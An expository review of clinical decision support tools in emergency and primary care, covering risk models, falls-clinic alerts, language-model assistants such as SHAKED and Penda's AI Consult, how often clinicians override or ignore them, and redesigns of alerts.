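The software first ran without showing clinicians its predictions, and the departments turned on the display one after another between December 2020 and February 2021. For the 11,348 visits after that, the critical-care model had an AUC of 0.85 and the hospital-care model 0.82. These figures exclude patients who already met the criteria when the doctor made the decision. For hospital care, that was about a fifth of all patients, and their doctors presumably didn't need a prediction.

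The study doesn't report how often doctors looked at the level or went along with it. It does compare admissions and deaths with those from earlier in the pandemic:

| Risk level | Admitted, before | Admitted, with the tool | Died within 24 hours, before | Died within 24 hours, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 (high) | 92.5% | 87.7% | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| 7–8 (elevated) | 83.5% | 79.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
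| 4–6 (moderate) | 48.4% | 44.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1–3 (low) | 9.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doctors admitted most high-risk patients and few low-risk ones both before and after they could see the tool's risk levels. As with the triage tool in Taylor's study, this agreement doesn't mean that the tool changed anyone's mind.

Admissions fell among high-risk patients and rose among low-risk ones, the opposite of what should have happened if the tool's risk levels had swayed doctors. This doesn't prove that doctors rejected the tool's advice, because the patients and the pressure on beds also changed. A low-risk patient might also need a bed for something the model wasn't predicting, such as surgery.

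Of the 1,214 high-risk patients, 35 died within a day, compared with about 82 expected at the earlier rate. The tool could have contributed to this fall by prompting doctors to send more of these patients straight to intensive care. Fewer had to be moved there in the first 24 hours after admission (8.5%, down from 11.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. The study also had no control group, and the earlier patients came from the first months of the pandemic, before vaccines and while doctors were still learning how to treat the disease. Hinson and colleagues say they can't reliably credit the tool for the fall in deaths.

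The rate of return visits within 72 hours, a rough measure of how often doctors send patients home too early, barely changed, from 5.6% before the tool to 5.9% with it.

### A referral to a falls clinic in Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin's alert covers patients aged 65 and over who have a primary care doctor in the same health system. A machine-learning model predicts whether the patient will return to an emergency department within six months because of a fall. If the risk is high, an alert appears while the clinician is completing the discharge. It offers a referral to a mobility and falls clinic, which the clinician can accept or reject, but doesn't advise against discharge.

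Barton, Maru and colleagues (2024) report in *Academic Detailing as a Health Information Technology Implementation Method* that the tool went live at the main site in July 2020. Since November 2020, clinicians have had to answer the alert before they can continue. Clinicians who don't refer a patient have therefore nearly always overridden the alert rather than simply not used the tool, though they can still reject the alert without reading it.

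Hekman, Cochran and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, give the counts up to April 2023 for a formal evaluation that began in February 2022:

| | Main academic site | Community site | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that triggered the alert | 1,007 | 319 | 1,326 |
| Referrals | 303 (30%) | 91 (29%) | 394 (30%) |

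Clinicians therefore overrode about 70% of the alerts. An even larger share of the remaining benefit was lost after they accepted an alert. The 394 referrals were for 339 patients, and only 45 of these patients (13%) took up the offer of an appointment. The clinic estimates that 80% of patients referred from elsewhere turn up.

If clinicians had accepted every alert and patients had responded at the same rate, there would have been about 150 appointments. If clinicians had still overridden 70% of alerts but 80% of referred patients had taken up the offer, there would have been about 270. The hospital probably had more to gain from persuading patients to take up referrals than from persuading clinicians to accept alerts.

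The clinic couldn't have seen all the extra patients anyway. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions*, a report on how the hospital tracks the alert, explains that managers adjust the cut-off to produce about five referrals a week, because that is what the clinic can handle. When clinicians accept 30% of alerts, five referrals require about 17 alerts. If clinicians accepted every alert, managers would raise the cut-off until there were only about five a week. The number of alerts clinicians see therefore depends partly on how many they reject.

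### Why clinicians declined the referral

Barton and colleagues held interviews of about ten minutes with 16 residents and advanced practice providers (such as physician assistants and nurse practitioners) who had recently seen the alert. Ten of the 16 generally agreed with its assessment of the patient's risk. Their reasons for declining were mostly about what would happen next.

One problem was that the alert appeared during the discharge paperwork, after some clinicians had already made their last visit to the patient's room. To refer the patient properly, they would have had to go back and start a new conversation, or hope that the nurse would explain. Others liked the timing because they were already on that screen and could make the referral in a click or two.

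Some overrides came from misunderstandings. Six clinicians thought the referral was only for patients who had come in because of a fall, although the model is meant to find people at risk whatever brought them in. Two confused the clinic with a cardiology clinic for people who faint. Three expected to have to write a justification, and one of them said they would have accepted the referral if they had known that none was required. The interviewer, an expert on the tool, corrected these mistakes on the spot, but the study didn't test whether the clinicians referred more patients afterwards.

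Other clinicians didn't refer patients who they thought wouldn't go. One judged this from the conversation, reasoning that patients who "don't even want to talk to me" would hardly want to see another doctor. This seems a fair guess, since only 13% of referred patients took up the offer. Clinicians also decided against referral when a patient seemed active and independent, or had surgery coming up and enough to deal with already.

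Clinicians responded to the alert differently when they were busy. One said they would ignore it on a hectic shift, while another said, "I just do the referral." Accepting the referral this way looks like success in the data, but it may involve no more thought than reflexively rejecting it. The hospital later found that clinicians had accepted referrals for patients in hospice care and for people who already attended the falls clinic. Overriding the alert would have been right for these patients, and the hospital has since stopped showing it for them.

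### Whether the falls alert prevents falls

The Wisconsin counts go only as far as appointments and don't include falls. CenterWatch's *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool* lists 31 August 2026 as the estimated completion date for the study of falls.

It uses a regression discontinuity, which compares patients who scored just above the cut-off with patients who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost alike except that only one triggered the alert, so a difference in falls would probably be due to the alert. But managers keep moving the cut-off, which makes this comparison harder. The same score might trigger an alert in March but not in June, partly because of how earlier patients and clinicians responded.

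*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way round this. The method calculates how far each patient would have been from the cut-off under the models and cut-offs in force at other times, then compares patients for whom those distances are similar. In a simulated heart-disease programme with a moving cut-off, it estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, when the true figure was 24.7. The researchers, who include two members of the falls team, haven't yet reported using it on the falls data.

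A better method can't fix the low uptake, though. The falls study's planners assumed that at least half of referrals would lead to a clinic visit, and calculated that they could detect a drop of ten percentage points in a fall risk of about 25%. So far, only 3.4% of alerts have led to an appointment. Even if the clinic prevented every fall among those patients, the risk across all flagged patients would drop by less than one point, so the study could easily find no effect even if the clinic works very well. Uptake had begun to improve by 2023, after the team changed how it described the clinic to patients. Some clinicians may also have given useful advice without making a referral.

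*Development and Health System Deployment of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Chatbot Intervention* describes how a Colorado health system took clinicians out of the process in 17 emergency departments. High-risk patients get a QR code in their discharge papers that opens a chatbot, which suggests local falls-prevention programmes. Doctors can't override this, but patients have to scan the code to see the suggestions.

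### Language models in 2024

Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on old emergency department notes from the University of California, San Francisco. They gave the models the patient's history and examination findings and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have a scan or get antibiotics. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what doctors had done.

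Both models recommended far too many admissions. In a sample of 10,000 visits, half of which had ended in admission, GPT-4-turbo recommended admitting 4,986 of the 5,000 patients whom doctors had admitted, but also 3,778 of the 5,000 whom they hadn't. Telling it to suggest admission only if "absolutely required" reduced the 3,778 to 2,982. In a more realistic mix of 1,000 visits, its accuracy on admission was 43% to 58%, depending on the wording of the question, compared with 83% for a resident physician working from the same notes.

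It also recommended too many scans, although the gap in accuracy was smaller (74% against 79% for the physician). It was more accurate than the physician on antibiotics (83% against 78%).

Newer models have replaced these two, so the results are a poor guide to what a language model would recommend today. They still illustrate how caution can make advice useless. In a department that admits 20% of its patients, a tool with GPT-4-turbo's error rates would recommend admitting about 81 of every 100 patients, and doctors would be right to override about 61 of those recommendations.

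### Nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, made in New York in September and October 2024. In the Mount Sinai hospital group, 574 triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted, and a model made the same prediction from the triage notes, vital signs and medical history. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%.

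About 20% of the patients were admitted, a rate that follows from the published accuracy figures. For every 1,000 patients, the results work out roughly as follows:

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, as predicted | 127 | 139 |
| Admitted, but predicted to go home | 69 | 57 |
| Not admitted, but predicted to be | 115 | 90 |
| Not admitted, as predicted | 689 | 714 |

The model did better on every row, but accuracy is a poor measure of how useful either was, because predicting that all 1,000 patients would go home would be about 80% accurate. Armstrong (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, found that nurses at a community hospital were 85.8% accurate, slightly better than Mount Sinai's model, but identified only 36.6% of the patients who were admitted.

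Adding the nurses' views to the Mount Sinai model didn't help. With a stricter cut-off, the model alone was 86.7% accurate, and the combination was 86.2% accurate. The study didn't test whether staff should override such a model, because the nurses never saw its predictions. The combination also counted every nurse's answer equally, whether the nurse was certain or guessing. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt confident. A nurse who overrode the model only when confident might therefore improve on it, even if her average prediction is worse.

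The nurses and the model also made their predictions at triage, when neither had blood results or scans. A doctor deciding hours later whether to admit a patient or send them home knows much more, and might have a good reason to depart from a prediction that was sensible at the time. The hospital wants the predictions mainly to plan beds earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the hospital intends to test the model in live use, including its effect on how long patients wait for a bed.

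The deeper problem is that a prediction counted as correct if it matched the doctor's decision, whether or not that decision was good for the patient. If the model predicted admission and the doctor sent the patient home, the prediction counted as an error, even if the patient came back by ambulance the next day. A doctor who overrode the model was therefore always counted as right. To find out which of them was right, researchers would have to follow the patients on whom they disagreed, both those sent home and those admitted, some of whom may not have needed a bed.

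## A language-model assistant that doctors used less as their shifts went on

The nurses at Mount Sinai never saw the model's predictions, so they had nothing to override. Emergency doctors at Rambam, a large hospital in Haifa, Israel, could choose to consult a language-model assistant, but they used it less as each shift went on and as the weeks passed.

The assistant, SHAKED, combines several large language models. Nature Medicine published a study of it, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system in the emergency department*, in August 2026. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

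### What SHAKED offers a doctor

Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) gives the hospital's account of the system, SHAKED. It compares a patient's history with similar cases, takes in laboratory results as they arrive, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. It also ranks patients by how urgently they need a scan. Doctors can type questions about a patient's file into a chat window instead of opening the records of dozens of old visits.

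The system also sends alerts about patients who looked stable at triage but may soon get worse. These pop up on the doctors' computers, according to *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות* ("From an apparent stroke to suspected abuse"), a report by Hadar (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. SHAKED is therefore partly an alert system and partly a tool doctors have to open. The usage figures describe how often doctors opened it, but Yesil doesn't explain whether a doctor who only read a pop-up counted as a user.

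Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, gives an example of its usefulness. A young woman arrived with one side of her face paralysed, and staff were preparing to treat her for a stroke. SHAKED flagged that she had had complex dental work two weeks earlier, which could have led to an infection pressing on the facial nerve. A specialist confirmed that the cause was her gums. A busy doctor could miss that, but Shelly chose the example, and it doesn't show how many alerts didn't help.

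### Four weeks in two units

The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of the emergency department. Doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED, and those in the other worked as usual. Yesil calls it a stage 1 trial under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early evaluations of AI tools in live care. Such studies mainly look for safety problems and practical obstacles.

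The researchers don't appear to have assigned patients at random. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a trial registration from Rambam that doesn't name SHAKED but has the same lead investigator, two-unit design and main outcomes. The registration describes an observational study of wings A and B, so the two groups may have differed in their patients or staff as well as their software.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. If about half the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, the upper limit for the adverse event rate there is roughly one in 190, by the rule of three. Doctors often didn't open the tool, so it had fewer chances to cause harm than there were patients in the unit.

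Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. The consultation cycle, the time it takes to get another specialty's opinion, was 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). In July 2026 the developers had claimed that SHAKED cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes.

Both accounts could be true. If 30% of patients were admitted and each of those patients left the department an hour sooner, the average stay would fall by only 18 minutes, which a study of this size could miss. The developers may also have measured a different period. But they named no comparison group, so the study is the better evidence.

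### Two separate declines

Over the four weeks, use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30%. Use also fell within each shift, with the odds of a doctor opening the tool 28% lower for each additional hour worked (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

A 28% drop in the odds is smaller than a 28% drop in use, but it compounds. Suppose a doctor opens SHAKED half the time at the start of a shift:

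| Hours into the shift | Odds of opening SHAKED | Share of occasions on which the doctor opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 7% |

Given the confidence interval, the figure at eight hours could be as low as 2% or as high as 18%. The calculation also assumes that the odds fall by the same proportion every hour, but the real decline may have been faster in some hours than others.

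Yesil writes that "shift fatigue directly drove this disengagement", which goes beyond the evidence. Fatigue during a shift can't easily explain the decline over four weeks. The drop from 68% to 30% cut the odds by a factor of five, about as much as working nearly five more hours would, and shifts presumably didn't get that much longer during the study.

Hours on shift are also not a measure of tiredness. Emergency doctors accumulate patients as a shift goes on, so a doctor in the sixth hour may be alert but have too many people to see. The doctor will already have assessed many of those patients, perhaps with SHAKED's help, and the remaining work is chasing results and arranging discharges. The later hours of a shift may fall at night, when there are fewer specialists to consult. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing doctors who worked at the same time of day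 but had started at different times, and by recording how many patients each was looking after.

Use may have declined over the weeks because the novelty wore off. Doctors try a new tool because it is new, or because its developers are there asking about it. Some may also have learned which patients it couldn't help with, in which case using it less was sensible. Four weeks at one hospital is too little to tell whether use would have settled at 30%, recovered or kept falling.

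Doctors may also have thought the tool was for someone else. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a researcher played the part of an automated system that gave emergency physicians diagnostic suggestions. The physicians were reluctant to include themselves among those who would benefit, and they disagreed about whether the system was suitable even for learners.

Radiology consultations were an exception, with the odds of doctors using SHAKED about three times as high (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). Yesil takes this to mean that doctors saved the tool for complex decisions. SHAKED may also have been most practical for radiology, since ranking scans is one of its main functions and a doctor who wants a scan soon has a reason to check it.

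How much doctors appear to use an assistant depends on what researchers count as use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* covers another hospital pilot, in which 28 senior physicians from nine specialties had a language model in the patient record for a month. Eighteen used it every day, and five gave up after first trying it. The active physicians averaged only 2.32 conversations a day, so their use per patient could easily have been below 30%, even though the number of daily users sounds more encouraging than the Rambam results.

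### Why better advice wouldn't have helped much

A doctor who doesn't open SHAKED hasn't overridden it, because they never see its advice. Yesil doesn't report how often doctors read a suggestion and rejected it, so the 30% doesn't imply a 70% override rate that could be compared with the 96% for opioid alerts in Colorado.

Whether the problem is low use or poor advice affects what to fix. Yesil doesn't specify what the 68% and 30% are percentages of. If they are shares of patients, then at 30% use and 99% appropriate outputs, about 30 in every 100 patients have a doctor who sees appropriate advice. Making the advice perfect would add less than one patient, while getting use back to 68% would add about 38.

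The drug alerts in Seoul had nearly the opposite problem. They appeared automatically, but few were relevant, so better alerts could have helped a lot.

Still, "appropriate" is a fairly low standard. If SHAKED suggests a chest X-ray and antibiotics for the 70-year-old with a fever and a cough, reviewers will rightly approve, but her doctor would have ordered both anyway. A tool could score 99 out of 100 on this test without changing what doctors do, and the doctors who stopped opening SHAKED may have noticed this. To find out whether it helps, the researchers would have to record the doctor's plan before and after reading the output and judge whether the changes were improvements.

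There is good evidence that language models can give emergency doctors information they lack. *AI in the emergency department* (2026) describes a study, published in Science in April 2026, in which researchers gave a model written notes from real emergency cases at a Boston hospital and had it diagnose each patient at several points in their care. At triage, when the least information was available, the model named the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two doctors.

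That is a large gap, and a big change from the models of 2024 that recommended admitting nearly everyone. But in the Boston study, the researchers put every case to the model. Suppose a department's doctors perform like the better of the two and adopt the model's diagnosis whenever they check it. If they check it for every patient, the share of correct diagnoses rises by 12 percentage points. If they check it for 30% of patients, chosen at random, the share rises by 3.6 points.

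If doctors opened the tool mainly when they were puzzled, they might get most of the benefit from a minority of cases. The danger is that they would have no reason to open it for a patient whose diagnosis seems obvious but is wrong, like the woman with the apparent stroke.

### Leaving one step to the doctor

SHAKED's developer has been worrying about a different problem, doctors relying on the system too much. Shahaf (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"), reports on a conference that ynet held with Rambam in October 2026, where Shelly warned that doctors who get constant help with decisions may lose the ability to make them. He compared this to using the navigation app Waze and had no doubt that people's own abilities had got worse.

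His remedy is to build gaps into the system's reasoning, so that the doctor has to supply one logical step before reaching a decision. He told the audience that humans make far more mistakes than such systems, but he wants doctors to supply that step because people want control over their own lives: "in the end you want to be the host."

Skill loss is a reasonable concern, though an analogy with Waze isn't much evidence for it, and the article appeared in cooperation with the hospital. The concern also seems less urgent for doctors who open the tool 30% of the time, since they get plenty of practice without it. Shelly's proposal could even reduce use further, because a doctor who won't open SHAKED for a complete answer in the eighth hour of a shift is unlikely to open it for a partial one. But having to complete the reasoning would keep doctors from accepting suggestions without thinking,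 which is a risk wherever use is high. The proposal needs a test that measures both how often doctors use the tool and how well they do without it.

### An assistant in Kenya that stopped waiting for a click

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried both a tool that clinicians had to open and one that opens automatically. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool, AI Consult, developed.

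In the first version, launched in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button, chose a topic and got comments from a language model. Penda's staff audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. They estimated that clinicians used the tool in about 60% of visits, and noticed many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct, practical comments.

At Penda, unlike at Rambam, use went up. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations from July to September 2024. In July, no clinic used it in more than 54% of consultations, but by September seven of the 16 used it in more than 60%. So falling use isn't inevitable, even when clinicians have to click to get advice. Clinical officers may have had more to gain from the advice than hospital doctors, and they saw one patient at a time. *Mixed-methods evaluation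 of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) also drew on the views of 42 Penda staff about the tool. Later researchers cite that work as evidence that the clinical officers saw the tool as an aid that left them in charge.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a system that runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews everything written so far and returns one of three colours. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

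Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was embarrassing. Checking after each section solved this, but acknowledging a red alert counted as finishing a section and set off another check. Clinicians testing the system got stuck in a cycle of red pop-ups, some about notes they were still writing, until the engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

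Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. At first, too many alerts were for details missing from the patient's history. These alerts weren't unreasonable, but fixing every problem they flagged would have meant writing notes in a way that nobody at Penda did. The team relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Clinicians still mentioned alert fatigue after the change. One complained of getting a red alert for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose.

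### Measuring the alerts that clinicians left unresolved

From January to April 2025, about half of Penda's clinicians had the new version. For the other half, it ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers knew which ones these clinicians would have seen. The researchers counted visits "left in red", where the final check of at least one section was still red.

The share of visits that ended in red is more informative than an override rate because it can be compared between clinicians who saw the alerts and those who didn't. At the start, it was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then fixed technical problems, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their own rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

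When a visit ends with a red alert, the clinician may not have seen the alert, may not have read it, or may have read it and disagreed. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts weren't reliably visible in those first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

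The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. During the first month, before the coaching, that group had only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from getting clinicians to act on the alerts.

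The results call for caution because the reviewers agreed only modestly with one another (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29) and judged written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to make longer and more complete. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 without it, and few emergency departments could spare the extra three minutes per patient.

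### A randomised trial of the Kenyan assistant

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

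The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

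The raw figures slightly favour the group without the tool and the adjusted ones favour the group with it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without. If treatment failed more often at clinics like that, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Either way, the trial didn't show that patients benefited. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, a very ambitious target, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

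Expert reviewers did rate the notes better when clinicians had the tool, and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so such tools may not always add the three minutes seen in the earlier study.

One possible reason for the weak result is that the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study had coaching and personal feedback. Another is that many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the first version of AI Consult in 2024 and may have learned from it.

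The trial also provides the best evidence on whether these clinicians were right to depart from a language model's advice. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

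The panel judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. That total includes cases where the clinician followed the advice, so it doesn't give the share of overrides that were unjustified. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so even if the panel judged all of those unjustified, it also judged at least 521 of the other 805 decisions (65%) unjustified. The reviewers could see the model's advice, which may have made them judge departures from it more harshly. In Seoul, where most alerts were irrelevant, reviewers approved of 92% of the doctors' responses.

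## Attempts to reduce overriding by changing the alerts

A hospital where most alerts are irrelevant, like the one in Seoul, needs fewer alerts, whereas Penda needed its clinicians to act on more of the alerts they received. Hospitals have tried changes ranging from deleting alerts to blocking the order outright, and much of the evidence on these changes comes from outside emergency departments.

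### Removing alerts and ranking them by severity

Some alerts have little to do with patients' safety, so hospitals can remove them with little loss. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors on 35 types of prescription alert. The second most disliked was a notice that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription with too many drugs. The hospital removed two types, including one that only identified a drug as powerful.

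Valley Children's Healthcare went much further, in a project that covered emergency, inpatient and outpatient staff. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026), a small team met every week, started with the alerts that fired most often and read the comments staff had left about them. One alert repeatedly reminded intensive care nurses to turn patients every two hours. The team moved the reminder to the nurses' task list and eventually switched the alert off. Over two years, the number of alerts fell by more than half, and the time staff spent on them fell from 143 to 65 hours a month.

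The riskiest step was to disable the alerts that warned staff when a child's condition was getting worse. Staff were already spotting these children before the software did. The hospital reports no evidence of delayed care since then, but it gives no figures. Missed deteriorations are also rare enough that one hospital could take years to notice a small increase.

Another hospital switched off every drug interaction alert of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the number of medication alerts and the share that clinicians accepted in the five months before and after the change. Neither measure can show whether any of the eliminated alerts had protected patients.

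Tiering keeps the minor alerts but makes them less prominent. The primer *Alert Fatigue* recommends interrupting clinicians only for severe alerts. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) found in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* that hospital clinicians complied more often when alerts were displayed differently according to severity. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this with a study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than the rest. Clinicians may need to learn that the top tier is reliable before they treat it differently, and they won't learn that if the hospital puts too many alerts in it.

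Hospitals also have reasons to keep alerts that nobody follows. The primer mentions the legal consequences of removing one. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators thought an alert was successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians thought it was successful if it changed what they did for patients.

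### Silencing repeats for the same patient

Clinicians in the New York primary care study overrode most repeats of reminders they had already overridden, so silencing repeats should remove many alerts with little downside. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, which did not concern emergency care, found that postponing an alert saved staff no time compared with completing it, partly because the postponed alert came back. The paper suggests a longer gap between repeats, or a limit of two or three per visit.

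*Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how a change to a pop-up about COVID-19 precautions backfired at the University of Rochester's hospitals in New York State. Staff complained of seeing it for patients they weren't treating, so in October 2022 the hospitals added a "Not on Care Team" button. The number of alerts went up. The button closed the pop-up without suppressing it, so it reappeared when the same person next opened the chart.

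Silencing repeat alerts is risky because the patient's condition may change. Suppose a doctor dismisses a dose warning at noon for the 70-year-old with a fever and a cough because her kidneys are working normally, but a blood test at four o'clock shows that they are failing. If the software silences the warning for the whole visit, the doctor won't see it when it applies. San Diego's sepsis alert carries the same risk during its eight-hour silence. A safer rule would lift the silence when a relevant result changes or another doctor takes over the patient's care.

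### Replacing pop-ups with passive displays

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest comparison of interruptive and passive alerts, a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from August 2022 to February 2023. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If it was 2% or more, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up and a line in the patient's summary panel, or the line alone. Clinicians who got only the line could point at it to open the same message as the pop-up.

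| | Pop-up | Passive display |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician chose to assess and documented it | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The odds of choosing an assessment were 17.7 times as high with the pop-up (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). The rate was about 11 times as high, not "18-fold" higher as the paper states. A year earlier, with no alert, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of similar patients, so the passive display seems not to have increased documentation.

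Clinicians still declined to assess the patient after more than half of the pop-ups. Of those who chose to assess the patient, only about half recorded an assessment. Some of the others may have done one without recording it, and some may have clicked whichever option closed the window.

The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevented suicide attempts, because neither group had any on record. The model's average risk estimate was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. Either the model greatly overstated the risk or the records missed attempts that other hospitals treated. If the risk really was much lower, clinicians had better reason to decline the assessment, and the 58% refusal rate is less worrying than it looks.

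An emergency department study found a smaller difference. Pevnick, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A Retrospective Analysis of Interruptive versus Non-interruptive Clinical Decision Support*, followed 42 emergency physicians at a hospital that replaced an interruptive alert with a passive one. The alert helped them identify patients who needed isolation to prevent the spread of infection. Physicians identified 24% of these patients with the interruptive alert and 14% with the passive one. Those who had never used the interruptive alert identified 7%. The others may have learned what to look for from the interruptive alert, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

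Rochester got the opposite result when it replaced its COVID-19 pop-up in emergency and inpatient care. In February 2023 it tried to cut the number of alerts by requiring two symptoms instead of one. In March it removed the pop-up from these areas and changed the COVID-19 test order form. If a doctor ordered the test and recorded that the patient had symptoms, the form added the precautions automatically.

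| Version | Admitted patients with symptoms who had precautions ordered |
|---|---|
| Pop-up for one symptom | 23% |
| Pop-up for two symptoms | 14% |
| Precautions added to the test order | 61% |

Pop-ups fell from 8,206 to 1,449 a week, and most of those that remained were presumably in the outpatient clinics that kept them. The pandemic was changing at the same time, so the order form may not have caused the whole drop. But doctors began ordering precautions about a minute before the test on average, instead of 20 minutes after it, which is hard to explain without the form.

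The designs called "passive" here differ greatly. At Vanderbilt, the clinician had to notice a line of text and then start a new task. At Rochester, the doctor was already filling in a form that ordered the precautions by default. The risk of such a default is that a doctor can order something unnecessary just as easily. Seoul's in-line drug alerts fall somewhere between these two designs.

A Boston emergency department also changed its order screen, adding a red highlight around the checkbox of any test or drug already ordered during the visit (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*). Clinicians saw the highlight before choosing an order, whereas a pop-up usually appears afterwards. Duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49% and duplicate scans by 40%, after adjustment for trends and how busy the department was.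 Duplicate drug orders showed no clear change, but there had been only 225 in the year before the change to the screen.

The unadjusted fall in duplicate scans was just 18%, from 956 to 782. The study also counted an order as an unintentional duplicate only if someone later cancelled one of the pair, so it missed duplicates that nobody caught. The researchers estimate that the highlight saved about 17 hours of staff time in a year. That is very little for a department with 55,000 annual visits, but the highlight caused almost no interruptions for clinicians.

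### Demanding a reason

Requiring a reason for each override is supposed to make the clinician stop and think, and to let the hospital learn which alerts are bad. Because typing takes time, many systems offer a list of reasons. The quickest one to select may be little evidence of what the clinician was thinking, as with "will monitor" in the Medina study. When giving a reason is optional, clinicians may not bother, as at Norwalk.

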